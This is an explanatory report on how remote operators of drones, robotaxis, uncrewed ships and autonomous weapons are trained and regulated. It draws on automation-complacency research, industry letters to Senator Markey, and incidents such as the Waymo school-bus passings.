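# Training remote operators to supervise autonomous and unmanned systems

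## What does a remote operator do?

A remote operator monitors, advises or controls an unmanned machine, such as a drone, ship, driverless taxi or lorry, from somewhere else. The operator usually works in a remote operation centre, where staff look after one machine or a whole fleet. Automation does most of the steering and navigating, but people stay involved because it sometimes fails or meets a situation that its designers did not plan for. Armed forces have flown aircraft this way for decades. The job is newer on public roads, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from letters that Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies sent to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Because the companies were describing themselves to a critic, the letters describe routine work well but contain little about failures.

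### An ordinary shift

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, an early shift typically runs from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. Agents leave their phones off the operations floor, log in, and wait in what the company calls a work assignment pool. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request, which the system assigns to a free agent certified for that type of question. Questions range from the trivial, such as whether the cabin is clean, to those about a path around an obstacle. The agent looks at the scene, answers, and returns to the pool. The next request may come from a car in another city. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software settles most of its questions before the agent replies.

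Shifts and breaks differ at other centres. Before every shift, staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, fill in a questionnaire that asks whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. They take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's specialists work twelve-hour day or night shifts and are told to leave their workstations during breaks. It is harder to establish how busy operators are, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

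### Who steers, who decides, who has to notice

Remote work on unmanned machines comes in three main kinds, and the division of labour tells them apart.

| | Who steers | Who decides what happens next | Who must notice trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Remote assistance | The machine | The machine, using the operator's answer | The machine |
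| Supervisory control | The machine | The operator sets goals; the machine works out the steps | The operator |

On the road, Tesla's remote operators mostly give advice, but they may drive a car themselves as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Even so, Electrek (2026), a trade news site, counted three crashes with a remote operator driving. In July 2025, one operator took over a car that would not move, accelerated, turned left and went up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

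Waymo rejects the comparison. In *Advice, not control* (2026), its head of operations wrote that agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests, with responses that the car's software may use or reject. Staffing figures support the claim about monitoring. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is more than 40 cars per agent and too many for one person to watch usefully at once. The line between advice and control is still a little blurred, because Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to clear a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, no one had used it outside training.

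People most often overlook the last column of the table. Even an assistant who does the job perfectly can't help with a hazard that the machine fails to recognise, because the machine will not send a request. A supervisor has to catch those hazards, which means paying attention through long stretches when nothing is wrong.

Parr, Harvey and colleagues compared competing definitions of remote operation in 2024 and also found no single accepted set of terms. SAE International, the vehicle engineers' standards body, recognises two kinds of remote operation, assistance and driving. Parr and her colleagues prefer four: monitoring, assistance, management and driving. In their scheme, "remote assistance" means helping passengers or the emergency services, while giving the car an instruction is "remote management". A Waymo employee who suggests a path around a parked van is therefore doing remote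 assistance under SAE's definitions and remote management under Parr's.

### Koopman's six roles

Phil Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question to start with, and he sorts the people around an automated machine into six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or remotely.

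An operator, in this narrower sense, runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering, even if software handles the speed. A supervisor watches the automation and steps in when it is about to go wrong, whether or not it has signalled for help. A decision-maker answers specific questions sent by the vehicle's software, such as what colour a traffic light is or whether the car may drive over an object in the road. A responder deals with an incident that has already disrupted the normal plan, such as a collision or a car that is stuck with no next move. People on standby wait to take up one of the other roles and have to stay alert enough to do so in time. Maintainers fuel, clean, diagnose and repair vehicles, and a remote maintainer might judge whether a car showing a fault warning can finish its trip.

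Whether a remote operator acts as a decision-maker or a responder depends on how well defined the problem is. Judging whether a light is red or green is a decision. When the machine cannot work out what to do next, the operator has an incident to manage and may need to phone the fire brigade. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Neither "driver" nor "assistant" describes this work well, and it can matter more than ordinary driving. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman recounts how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco sent a crash alert to its operations centre, then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging a pedestrian trapped underneath. Had the car waited, the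 outcome would have depended on whether a responder worked out where the pedestrian was.

The two-way split also misclassifies the supervisor. Someone whose only control is a stop button never steers, and so does not count as a driver under the steering-wheel test, but still has the whole duty of noticing danger. One employee may also move from standby to decision-maker to responder within a minute, and each role requires different skills. Koopman wants states to regulate all these roles, and the companies disagree. The taxonomy is useful whichever side is right because it describes tasks without settling who is liable.

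### Four kinds of remote work

Industries combine these roles differently. A large military drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator, often with a third person handling intelligence. They stay with one aircraft for hours, talk constantly, and move between operating and supervising as the autopilot does more or less of the flying. This is the closest of the four settings to an airline cockpit, where crew resource management, the team training discussed later, began.

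Work in a shore centre for uncrewed ships is slower. A large ship can need a mile or more to stop, so a navigator ashore may have many minutes to notice a developing collision, but few effective options once that time has passed. The job is mostly supervision, with engineers on hand for the machinery.

In a robotaxi centre, an agent is in contact with each vehicle for seconds and has seen none of its journey up to that point. Colleagues sit nearby, but each is usually handling a separate request.

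A person in charge of many small drones assigns areas or routes and lets software fly each aircraft, because one person can't steer them all individually. The skill lies in choosing which drone needs attention at any given moment. How many machines one operator can manage depends on support and workload, which this report covers later.

### Situation awareness and what distance removes

All of these jobs depend on situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The idea goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street, takes it to mean that children are playing nearby, and slows down before any child appears has done all three. Foreseeing is the hardest to do from a distance, because it depends on knowing how the scene has been changing, and an operator who connects on request didn't see what happened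 earlier.

Remote operators can lose physical cues that people on board get directly. A driver feels a wheel climb the kerb, and a ship's engineer may hear a failing bearing before any gauge moves. A remote operator gets such cues only if somebody fitted a sensor and designed a way to present the reading. Companies differ in what they pass on. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi firm, can see and hear what the car's own system picks up, while agents at Motional, another robotaxi developer, have the exterior sensors and cameras but no sound from the cabin. Vision also narrows, even when cameras cover the full circle around a vehicle, because the operator sees the views as panels on a screen and has to decide which one to check instead of glancing over a shoulder.

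Remote operators see the road after a short delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected average one-way delays for signals travelling from the car to the operator, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds before the operator sees its position, and any command takes more time to reach the car. The senator's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of this size can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

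Waymo and the senator's staff disagree about how much the extra delay to overseas centres matters. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its overseas ones. The company likens these delays to the blink of an eye, while the staff describe the overseas figure as two-thirds higher. The extra tenth of a second matters for remote control, but for assistance it is small beside the seconds an agent needs to grasp the scene and reply, which are the greater concern. Parr and her co-authors doubt that an operator could understand a collision quickly enough to change anything in its first moments. They see the fallback state, the safest condition a machine can reach without help, as a way to give the operator time to catch up after the car stops.

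Finally, the operator is not on board, and so is not in danger if the aircraft crashes. That could help, since a person who isn't frightened may think more clearly, and a tired operator can hand over to a colleague. It could also make warnings easier to dismiss. This risk is plausible but hard to separate from the effects of boredom and poor displays, so it shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

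### Oversight and control

Recent writing on artificial intelligence also uses the terms "control" and "oversight", often interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them mainly by timing and purpose. Control happens before or during an event and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and policy, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. For example, a Tesla operator who moves a stranded car out of a junction exercises control, while the team lead who audits a sample of those sessions each week provides oversight.

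Remote assistance falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood describe a preventive kind of oversight in which an automatic detector alerts a person, who can then intervene. They point out that this prevents nothing unless the person has some control to use. They also warn that a human "in the loop" whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided can lend "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is really automatic.

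*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight differently, as deliberate monitoring plus intervention to reduce risk. This includes stepping in while the system runs, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. The two papers still agree on the practical point. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise the need and enough influence to act on it. An operator with a stop button but a frozen video feed lacks the understanding, while one who can see everything but only send suggestions lacks the influence.

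### When the answer is only yes or no

The definitions are hardest to apply to remote agents who only answer a vehicle's questions. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent its remote agents the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, as the NTSB recounts. Nobody was hurt. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, including one ahead of the Waymo car and one behind it.

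By the industry's definition, the agent gave information and the car did the driving. As a safeguard, the companies' software checks every suggestion and rejects unsafe ones. Waymo has published a video of a car that delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This check does protect against collisions, but a path clear of obstacles can still be illegal to take. The check protects much less against a wrong answer about what something is, because the software refers that question to a person when its own classification is uncertain.

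Koopman argues that in such cases, either the person's answer can change what the vehicle does, so the person has helped to decide and owes reasonable care, or it can't, and asking was a waste of time. Waymo partly answers this by saying that its cars sometimes ask for extra context when they could confidently proceed anyway. The answer might then be one piece of evidence among several, and the agent's share in the outcome would be smaller but not zero. In Austin, for example, the car had stopped and set off again after the "No". In a similar case in January 2024, a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car.

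Under the French Ministry for Transportation's guidance *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a remote operator may approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but the system remains responsible for carrying it out safely. The ministry still treats that approval as a remote intervention, which only an authorised person may perform.

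## Why do people miss automation's mistakes, and can training help?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo agent wrongly told a car in Austin that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. The scene would have been easy to read for anyone standing in the street. It was daylight, with a clear sky and a dry road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus's red lights were flashing, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the agent replied, and the Waymo car then drove past it too.

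Investigators have not settled on a cause. The board describes its account as preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstated the board's findings. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that a Waymo car later passed another Austin school bus, on 25 March.

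Software may also have contributed to the violations. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports the company's explanation that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then continuing. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began to examine whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Some of these cars may have passed a bus because a person gave a wrong answer, and others may have done so with no person involved.

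It is hard to draw a lesson about training from this. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a fairly thorough programme. Trainees attend lectures on what the driving software can do, shadow experienced agents and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before handling it live, and they requalify every six months. Agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they complete remedial training. If Waymo followed these rules, the agent in Michigan had already passed a test on this kind of question, so passing evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will get a plain case right.

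One error can't show that the training was poor, though. Waymo treats its incident records as confidential, so outsiders can't compare this answer with all the correct ones, and the board has not described what the agent's screen showed. Waymo grades agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could push them to answer quickly, but there is no evidence that it did so here. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence, whether the video was out of date, and why the car followed unsafe guidance. Only the licence question concerns the agent's preparation, and it is probably the least promising of the three, because the Waymo agents without American licences work in the Philippines.

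### Four ways to miss a mistake

Psychologists were studying this kind of failure long before robotaxis existed. Four explanations are common, and it helps to distinguish them because training affects each one differently.

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. After repeated checks of the screen turn up nothing, a supervisor's mind drifts between checks and vigilance falls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, put the limit of sustained attention at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. Some managers tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A later review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient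 attention over hours.

Automation complacency can look the same from outside, but a complacent operator is able to concentrate and attends to something else instead. Suppose a drone's software has classified 200 objects correctly. Checking each one took effort and only confirmed what was already on the screen, so the next check looks like wasted time. Skipping it does no harm, which makes the one after that easier to skip. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe this as a loop that can reinforce itself, and the more reliable the machine is, the more likely this becomes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency shows up mainly when other work competes for the operator's attention.

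Relying too much on an automated aid leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that researchers generally speak of complacency only when too little checking has led to a failure. Complacency is therefore easier to allege after an accident than to notice in an operator who checks too little but hasn't yet had one.

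Operators also need a mental picture of the process they are supervising. Someone who runs a process by hand knows the latest readings and has also worked out what will probably happen next and what to do about it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who takes over from automation in a hurry lacks this picture and must act on very little information. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. For instance, an autopilot may hold a damaged ship on course by applying more and more rudder, so the ship's track stays straight until the rudder reaches its limit.

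Manual skill fades too. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Without practice, the expert starts to perform like the beginner. This matters because people usually take over when something has gone wrong and the machine needs more skilful handling than usual. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found similar difficulties when people returned to manual work after using the most automated aid they tested.

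These problems affect remote jobs differently. Vigilance matters most for supervisors, such as a navigator ashore watching a quiet ship, while fading skill matters most for anyone who may have to steer. The agent in Austin had neither problem, because the software had pointed to the bus and there was nothing to steer. The missing mental picture is a better explanation, since the agent joined a scene that was already under way. Complacency is also possible. If the answer to most questions about school buses is "No", an agent may come to expect it, but that is a guess.

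### Better automation, less practice

Bainbridge argued that designers automate every task they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of hard and unusual jobs. They also ask the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people keep their knowledge and skills only if they use them, and the operator now uses them only when the automation fails. As the automation improves, failures become rarer, so the operator has less recent practice when one happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest spending on training.

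She saw a second difficulty in the monitoring itself. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check in real time that each decision is correct and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is not obvious why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

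Bainbridge's argument is more than forty years old and concerns chemical plants and power stations, so it needs some adjusting. She made an exception for processes that can be shut down simply and cheaply, which she thought a machine should shut down automatically. A robotaxi that can pull over comes close to this exception, though pulling over made matters worse for the pedestrian under the Cruise car. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so her argument applies more strongly to drones.

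Pooling also weakens the argument where routine requests are concerned. Waymo reports that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust staffing to match. If fewer agents cover more cars, each agent could answer as many requests per shift as before. Pooling doesn't help with rare events, however. For example, Waymo has a tool for slowly moving a stranded car off a fast road, but by February 2026 agents had used it only in training. The first agent to need it on a real motorway will have only simulator practice to rely on.

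Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Remote operation may be at the same stage now. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed vehicle operators as remote specialists, and Tesla tries to hire people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience. These people know how a lorry or a taxi behaves because they have driven one, but there will be fewer of them to hire if driverless vehicles succeed.

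### Letting trainees see the automation fail

The best-tested remedy is to let trainees see the automation fail before they rely on it. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. An automated assistant raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested what to do. Students could check it against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading appeared only after a click and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could measure how much the students checked.

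All the students were told that the assistant might fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, it then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the other, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter told the students afterwards how well they had detected faults. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes and encountered 14 more faults. The assistant failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

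The first time the assistant stayed silent, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in practice. The second group had also been checking more often during quiet periods, at about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. Each group had about a dozen people, so one person shifts the miss rates by eight points or more, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

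The difference had almost disappeared by the second silent fault, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others missed. By then the warned students had experienced a real failure and learned from it what the others had learned during practice. So this kind of training mostly teaches the lesson earlier. That still matters a lot to a company whose operators would otherwise learn it from a failure involving a real aircraft or pedestrian.

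The training also had a narrow effect. It taught students that the assistant could miss a fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. When it gave a wrong one, 74% of them followed it, and the two groups did equally badly. In an earlier experiment, Manzey and two colleagues had trainees practise with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees then checked diagnoses more carefully but did no extra checking when the system raised no alarm. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training has to include failures of every main function. For a robotaxi agent, that would mean practising on cars that propose a bad route, cars that ask the wrong question and cars that fail to ask one when they should.

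In 2010, Reichenbach and colleagues tested a larger group of 88 engineering students on a newer version of the same simulation. The students first learned to find faults without help and had to pass a test to take part. The researchers warned all of them to check the assistant's diagnoses every time. The assistant gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone one at the end, after either five or twenty correct ones. Of the students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis, 20% followed the final one, compared with 4.5% of those who had, although the full count is less clear-cut.

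| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit is in the top row. After twenty correct diagnoses, about two hours of work, the groups differed by one person. The protection may have worn off, which would fit the students' trust ratings, which dropped sharply after the early failure and gradually recovered over the next ten correct diagnoses. The apparent fading may also be noise, because so few people made the error. But students who had met the early failure looked up slightly more of the relevant readings throughout the session, 97% against 92%.

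Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts in a real job. Bahner's students went from training to test on the same day, and Reichenbach's encountered their first failure during the session. A remote operator might go months between serious errors. The failure rate in Bahner's practice session, two in ten, was also far higher than anyone would tolerate in a working system. If the effect fades within hours or days, operators would need regular practice with failures, and renewing a certificate every six months would not be enough.

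Bainbridge thought it a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators made every decision themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work and made the overall result worse. Training on a simulator is more complicated than injecting fake failures into live work, but it avoids this problem as long as the trainee knows which system is the simulator.

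### Unannounced and unfamiliar scenarios

Trainees who know that a session is about sensor failure will find the failure. The obvious improvement is to vary the scenarios and not tell trainees what to expect. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested this on airline pilots in a simulator in 2018, and reported that pilots who had trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios did better when they later faced a surprise.

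Bainbridge had already explained why training should help. No trainer can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so practising a fixed response to each known fault leaves operators unprepared for the others. But trainers can use rare events unfamiliar to the trainee to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. She also thought classroom theory would do little without practical exercises, because people understand and remember facts about a system when they have used them to solve a problem, and otherwise forget them.

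Bainbridge argued that how realistic a simulator needs to be depends on the skill being taught. Simple pictures are enough when the fault is visible in a single view of the controls. Operators who must notice a change over time need a dynamic simulation, and those who must react quickly and accurately need a high-fidelity simulator. By that reasoning, still images could teach an agent to recognise an extended stop arm, but a navigator learning to spot a slowly developing collision needs a dynamic simulation.

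*Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (Tyler, Adavikottu et al., 2025) reviews much research supporting realistic simulators for drone pilots, excavator drivers and robotic surgeons. It also cites work on a virtual F-16 cockpit in which adjusting the training to the trainee's mental workload worked better than a fixed programme. Most of these benefits are in handling the machine, such as steering precisely or avoiding an obstacle. Such training helps keep skills from fading, but it does not necessarily make operators better at questioning the machine's software.

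Waymo's practice of replaying recorded events is realistic almost by definition, and it lets trainers choose cases that previous agents got wrong. But recordings contain only what has already happened, so a programme based on them also needs some invented cases. It needs some ordinary cases too, in which nothing is wrong, or trainees will learn to expect a problem in every clip.

### Telling people where the system fails

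Lectures on how a system works are cheap, and nearly every company gives them, but the evidence that they change behaviour is weak. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates simulated flying tasks. They had to keep a moving target centred, watch gauges and press a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

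The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students working without an aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so ignorance of its flaws can't explain this. They relied on it anyway, presumably because the tracking task kept their hands and eyes busy. Teaching them its true reliability would, if anything, have given them a reason to check less. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the group without it, so switching it off would have been a mistake.

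The Berlin experiments fit the same pattern. In Bahner's study, most of the students who were warned that failures might happen still missed the first one. A general warning gives people nothing to look for. More specific teaching might work better, especially when combined with practice. For example, trainees could learn the situations in which a car confuses a school bus with other large yellow vehicles, then sort a set of cases.

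People can miss an AI model's mistakes even on questions where the model has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 such questions, which researchers passed to people because of the model's low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The participants were not remote operators and the experiment did not test training, but the set-up resembles remote assistance, where the system refers mainly ambiguous cases to a person.

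People who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. How a question is presented to operators may therefore matter more than what they have learned about the system.

### What the Patriot crews had practised

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot could identify and engage targets largely by itself. Its crew sat in a van watching symbols on a screen, with no view of the sky and seconds to decide. They were supervisors in this report's sense, because their job was to stop the system when it was wrong.

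John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, thought the crews' training had not prepared them well to catch the system's mistakes. They had practised the steps for operating it until these became routine, and had learned to trust its output. They had learned very little about how to judge whether a symbol marked as a missile was likely to be one, given its speed, its height and the other aircraft nearby. Hawley wanted crews to develop expertise in air defence, which takes much longer than learning to operate the system.

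Bainbridge had made almost the same complaint about control rooms twenty years earlier. No set of procedures covers every event, so companies count on operators to handle the rest. She found it ironic "to train operators in following instructions" and then to depend on their intelligence.

Drills are still useful. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. For slower ones, she thought that well-practised manual responses could buy time, provided that operators rehearse them often on a good simulator. A remote operator should be able to stop a vehicle without thinking about where the button is, but repeating the sequence doesn't teach them when to press it. We can't tell from the Patriot case how much difference better judgement would have made, because other things also went wrong in 2003, including the equipment for recognising friendly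 aircraft. But a new remote operation centre is likely to make much the same mistake of favouring drills over judgement, because drills are far easier to write down, teach in a week and test.

### Where training stops helping

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also wrote that training and instructions cannot prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice, whether they work alone or in teams. The Berlin experiments, which Manzey helped to run, are compatible with these conclusions. Experience of failure made errors less common, but some people still made them.

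In a cruder example, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes car drivers who put an object on the steering wheel to defeat systems that check whether their hands are on it. These drivers already know they are supposed to pay attention, so they would learn nothing new from another lecture on the software's limits.

Even people who check the readings can miss what they show. Reichenbach and colleagues examined the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not looked up all the readings they needed. The other five had looked up everything, so a supervisor who reviewed only the log would have found no fault in their checking. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw, and the fifth apparently noticed that the readings contradicted the assistant but followed it anyway. Telling people to check more might have helped the first six, but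 it is unclear what instruction would have helped the others.

Vigilance is the hardest of the four problems to fix through training. Bainbridge thought that monitoring for unlikely events was humanly impossible, so she proposed automatic alarms rather than practice at concentrating. That leaves open who would notice a broken alarm. Tyler and colleagues describe an experiment in which half an hour of weak electrical stimulation through the scalp during training improved performance on visual search tasks by 25%. They advocate the technology but accept that its effect on industrial safety still needs research. A better score on a half-hour search task also doesn't show that an operator would catch one bad track at the end of a night shift.

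In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature on human oversight of automated systems and described the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent. They argue that an overseer needs self-control as well as knowledge and the power to act. In their example of a remote operation centre, oversight fails if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering, however willing they are.

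*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the problem to the user, the technical design and the organisation. Training can address the user's part by giving operators recent experience of the machine's typical failures, keeping their manual skills fresh and letting them practise judging unusual cases. But an operator who has watched a quiet screen for two hours needs a break or a different task, which the employer has to provide.

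## What training do regulators and industry standards require?

As of early December 2026, most laws that mention remote operators require employers to train them but let employers decide how. The documents that specify hours, simulators and examinations are nearly all voluntary, and the most detailed ones concern ships. Companies therefore set their own rules. Waymo, for instance, chooses to retest its agents every six months and could change that policy.

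### Drones: from licensed pilots to trained staff

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets standards for a remote pilot licence in Annex 1 to the Chicago Convention, which deals with licensing aviation staff. The standards became applicable on 3 November 2022 and cover pilots of drones that fly internationally under instrument flight rules, in the same airspace as airliners. Candidates must be at least 18 and medically fit, complete approved training, and demonstrate the required knowledge and skill. Member states, rather than ICAO, issue the licences. They write the standards into national law and must notify ICAO where their rules differ, so a pilot has to follow the national version.

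Most commercial drones are small and never leave the country. In the United States, a person who flies one for work needs a remote pilot certificate under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. The certificate requires a knowledge test and refresher training every two years, but no flight test. Part 107 also limits the pilot to one aircraft at a time, within sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. According to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026), a company with a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight might manage a handful of drones at once today. Under the proposed Part 108 rules, the number could reach 100 or 200.

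Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the White House's regulatory review office has had the final version since 10 July 2026. Congress set a deadline of 7 December, but Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on 3 December. The final text may differ from the proposal.

The proposed Part 108 would drop the individual pilot certificate for these flights and make the operating company responsible for training. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, whose duties would include ensuring that staff are adequately trained, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* adds that supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Below them, flight coordinators would exercise supervisory control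 of the aircraft. AIN describes a coordinator who gives high-level commands through the automation, monitors the flights and intervenes when necessary. Each role would have its own knowledge and training requirements, but neither would need an FAA certificate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* says training would also recur and would have to cover new systems such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its position.

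*Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the change because it better reflects how companies manage their drone programmes. The argument has some merit. Passing a test on airspace and weather proves little about someone's ability to supervise a hundred aircraft that fly themselves, and an employer can teach its own software, routes and the faults its fleet tends to have. But under the proposal, the person who decides whether the training is good enough would work for the company that pays for it and, unlike an outside examiner, would have a stake in filling the next day's shift.

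Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) still certifies individuals. Its *Training Manual Template RPC-L2* sets out a course for flying beyond visual line of sight in airspace where a drone is very unlikely to meet other aircraft. Applicants must already hold the certificate one level below and have logged at least 50 flight hours. Flying a drone for 50 hours doesn't show that an applicant could supervise several.

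### Weapons with autonomous functions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has bound the American armed forces in its current form since January 2023. It requires them to provide and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The controls must also make sense to a trained operator and include clear procedures for switching those functions on and off.

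On paper, this answers John Hawley's complaint that Patriot crews learned how to run the system but not how to judge its output. However, the directive doesn't specify training hours or require a test, and each service designs its own courses. A service could try to comply with a lecture on the system's limits or with weeks of simulated misidentifications, and the evidence on training suggests the simulations would do far more good. The directive also excludes unarmed drones, so surveillance drone crews train under their service's ordinary flying rules.

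### Robotaxis and lorries

The United States has no federal training standard for people who assist driverless cars. California wrote an early state rule in 2018 for companies testing cars with nobody on board. It required them to maintain a training programme for remote operators, certify that each operator had completed enough training to do the job safely, and check that each held the right class of driving licence. The state did not set a syllabus or test the operators itself. In April 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a much broader rewrite, with separate provisions for remote drivers and remote assistants. A California law that took effect in July 2026 also requires driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link so that emergency crews at the scene can speak to a remote operator. Companies therefore have to prepare their staff to talk to firefighters and police as well as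 to handle requests generated by the software.

The industry's own guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers that works under SAE. Its 2023 best practice for remote assistance is not legally binding.

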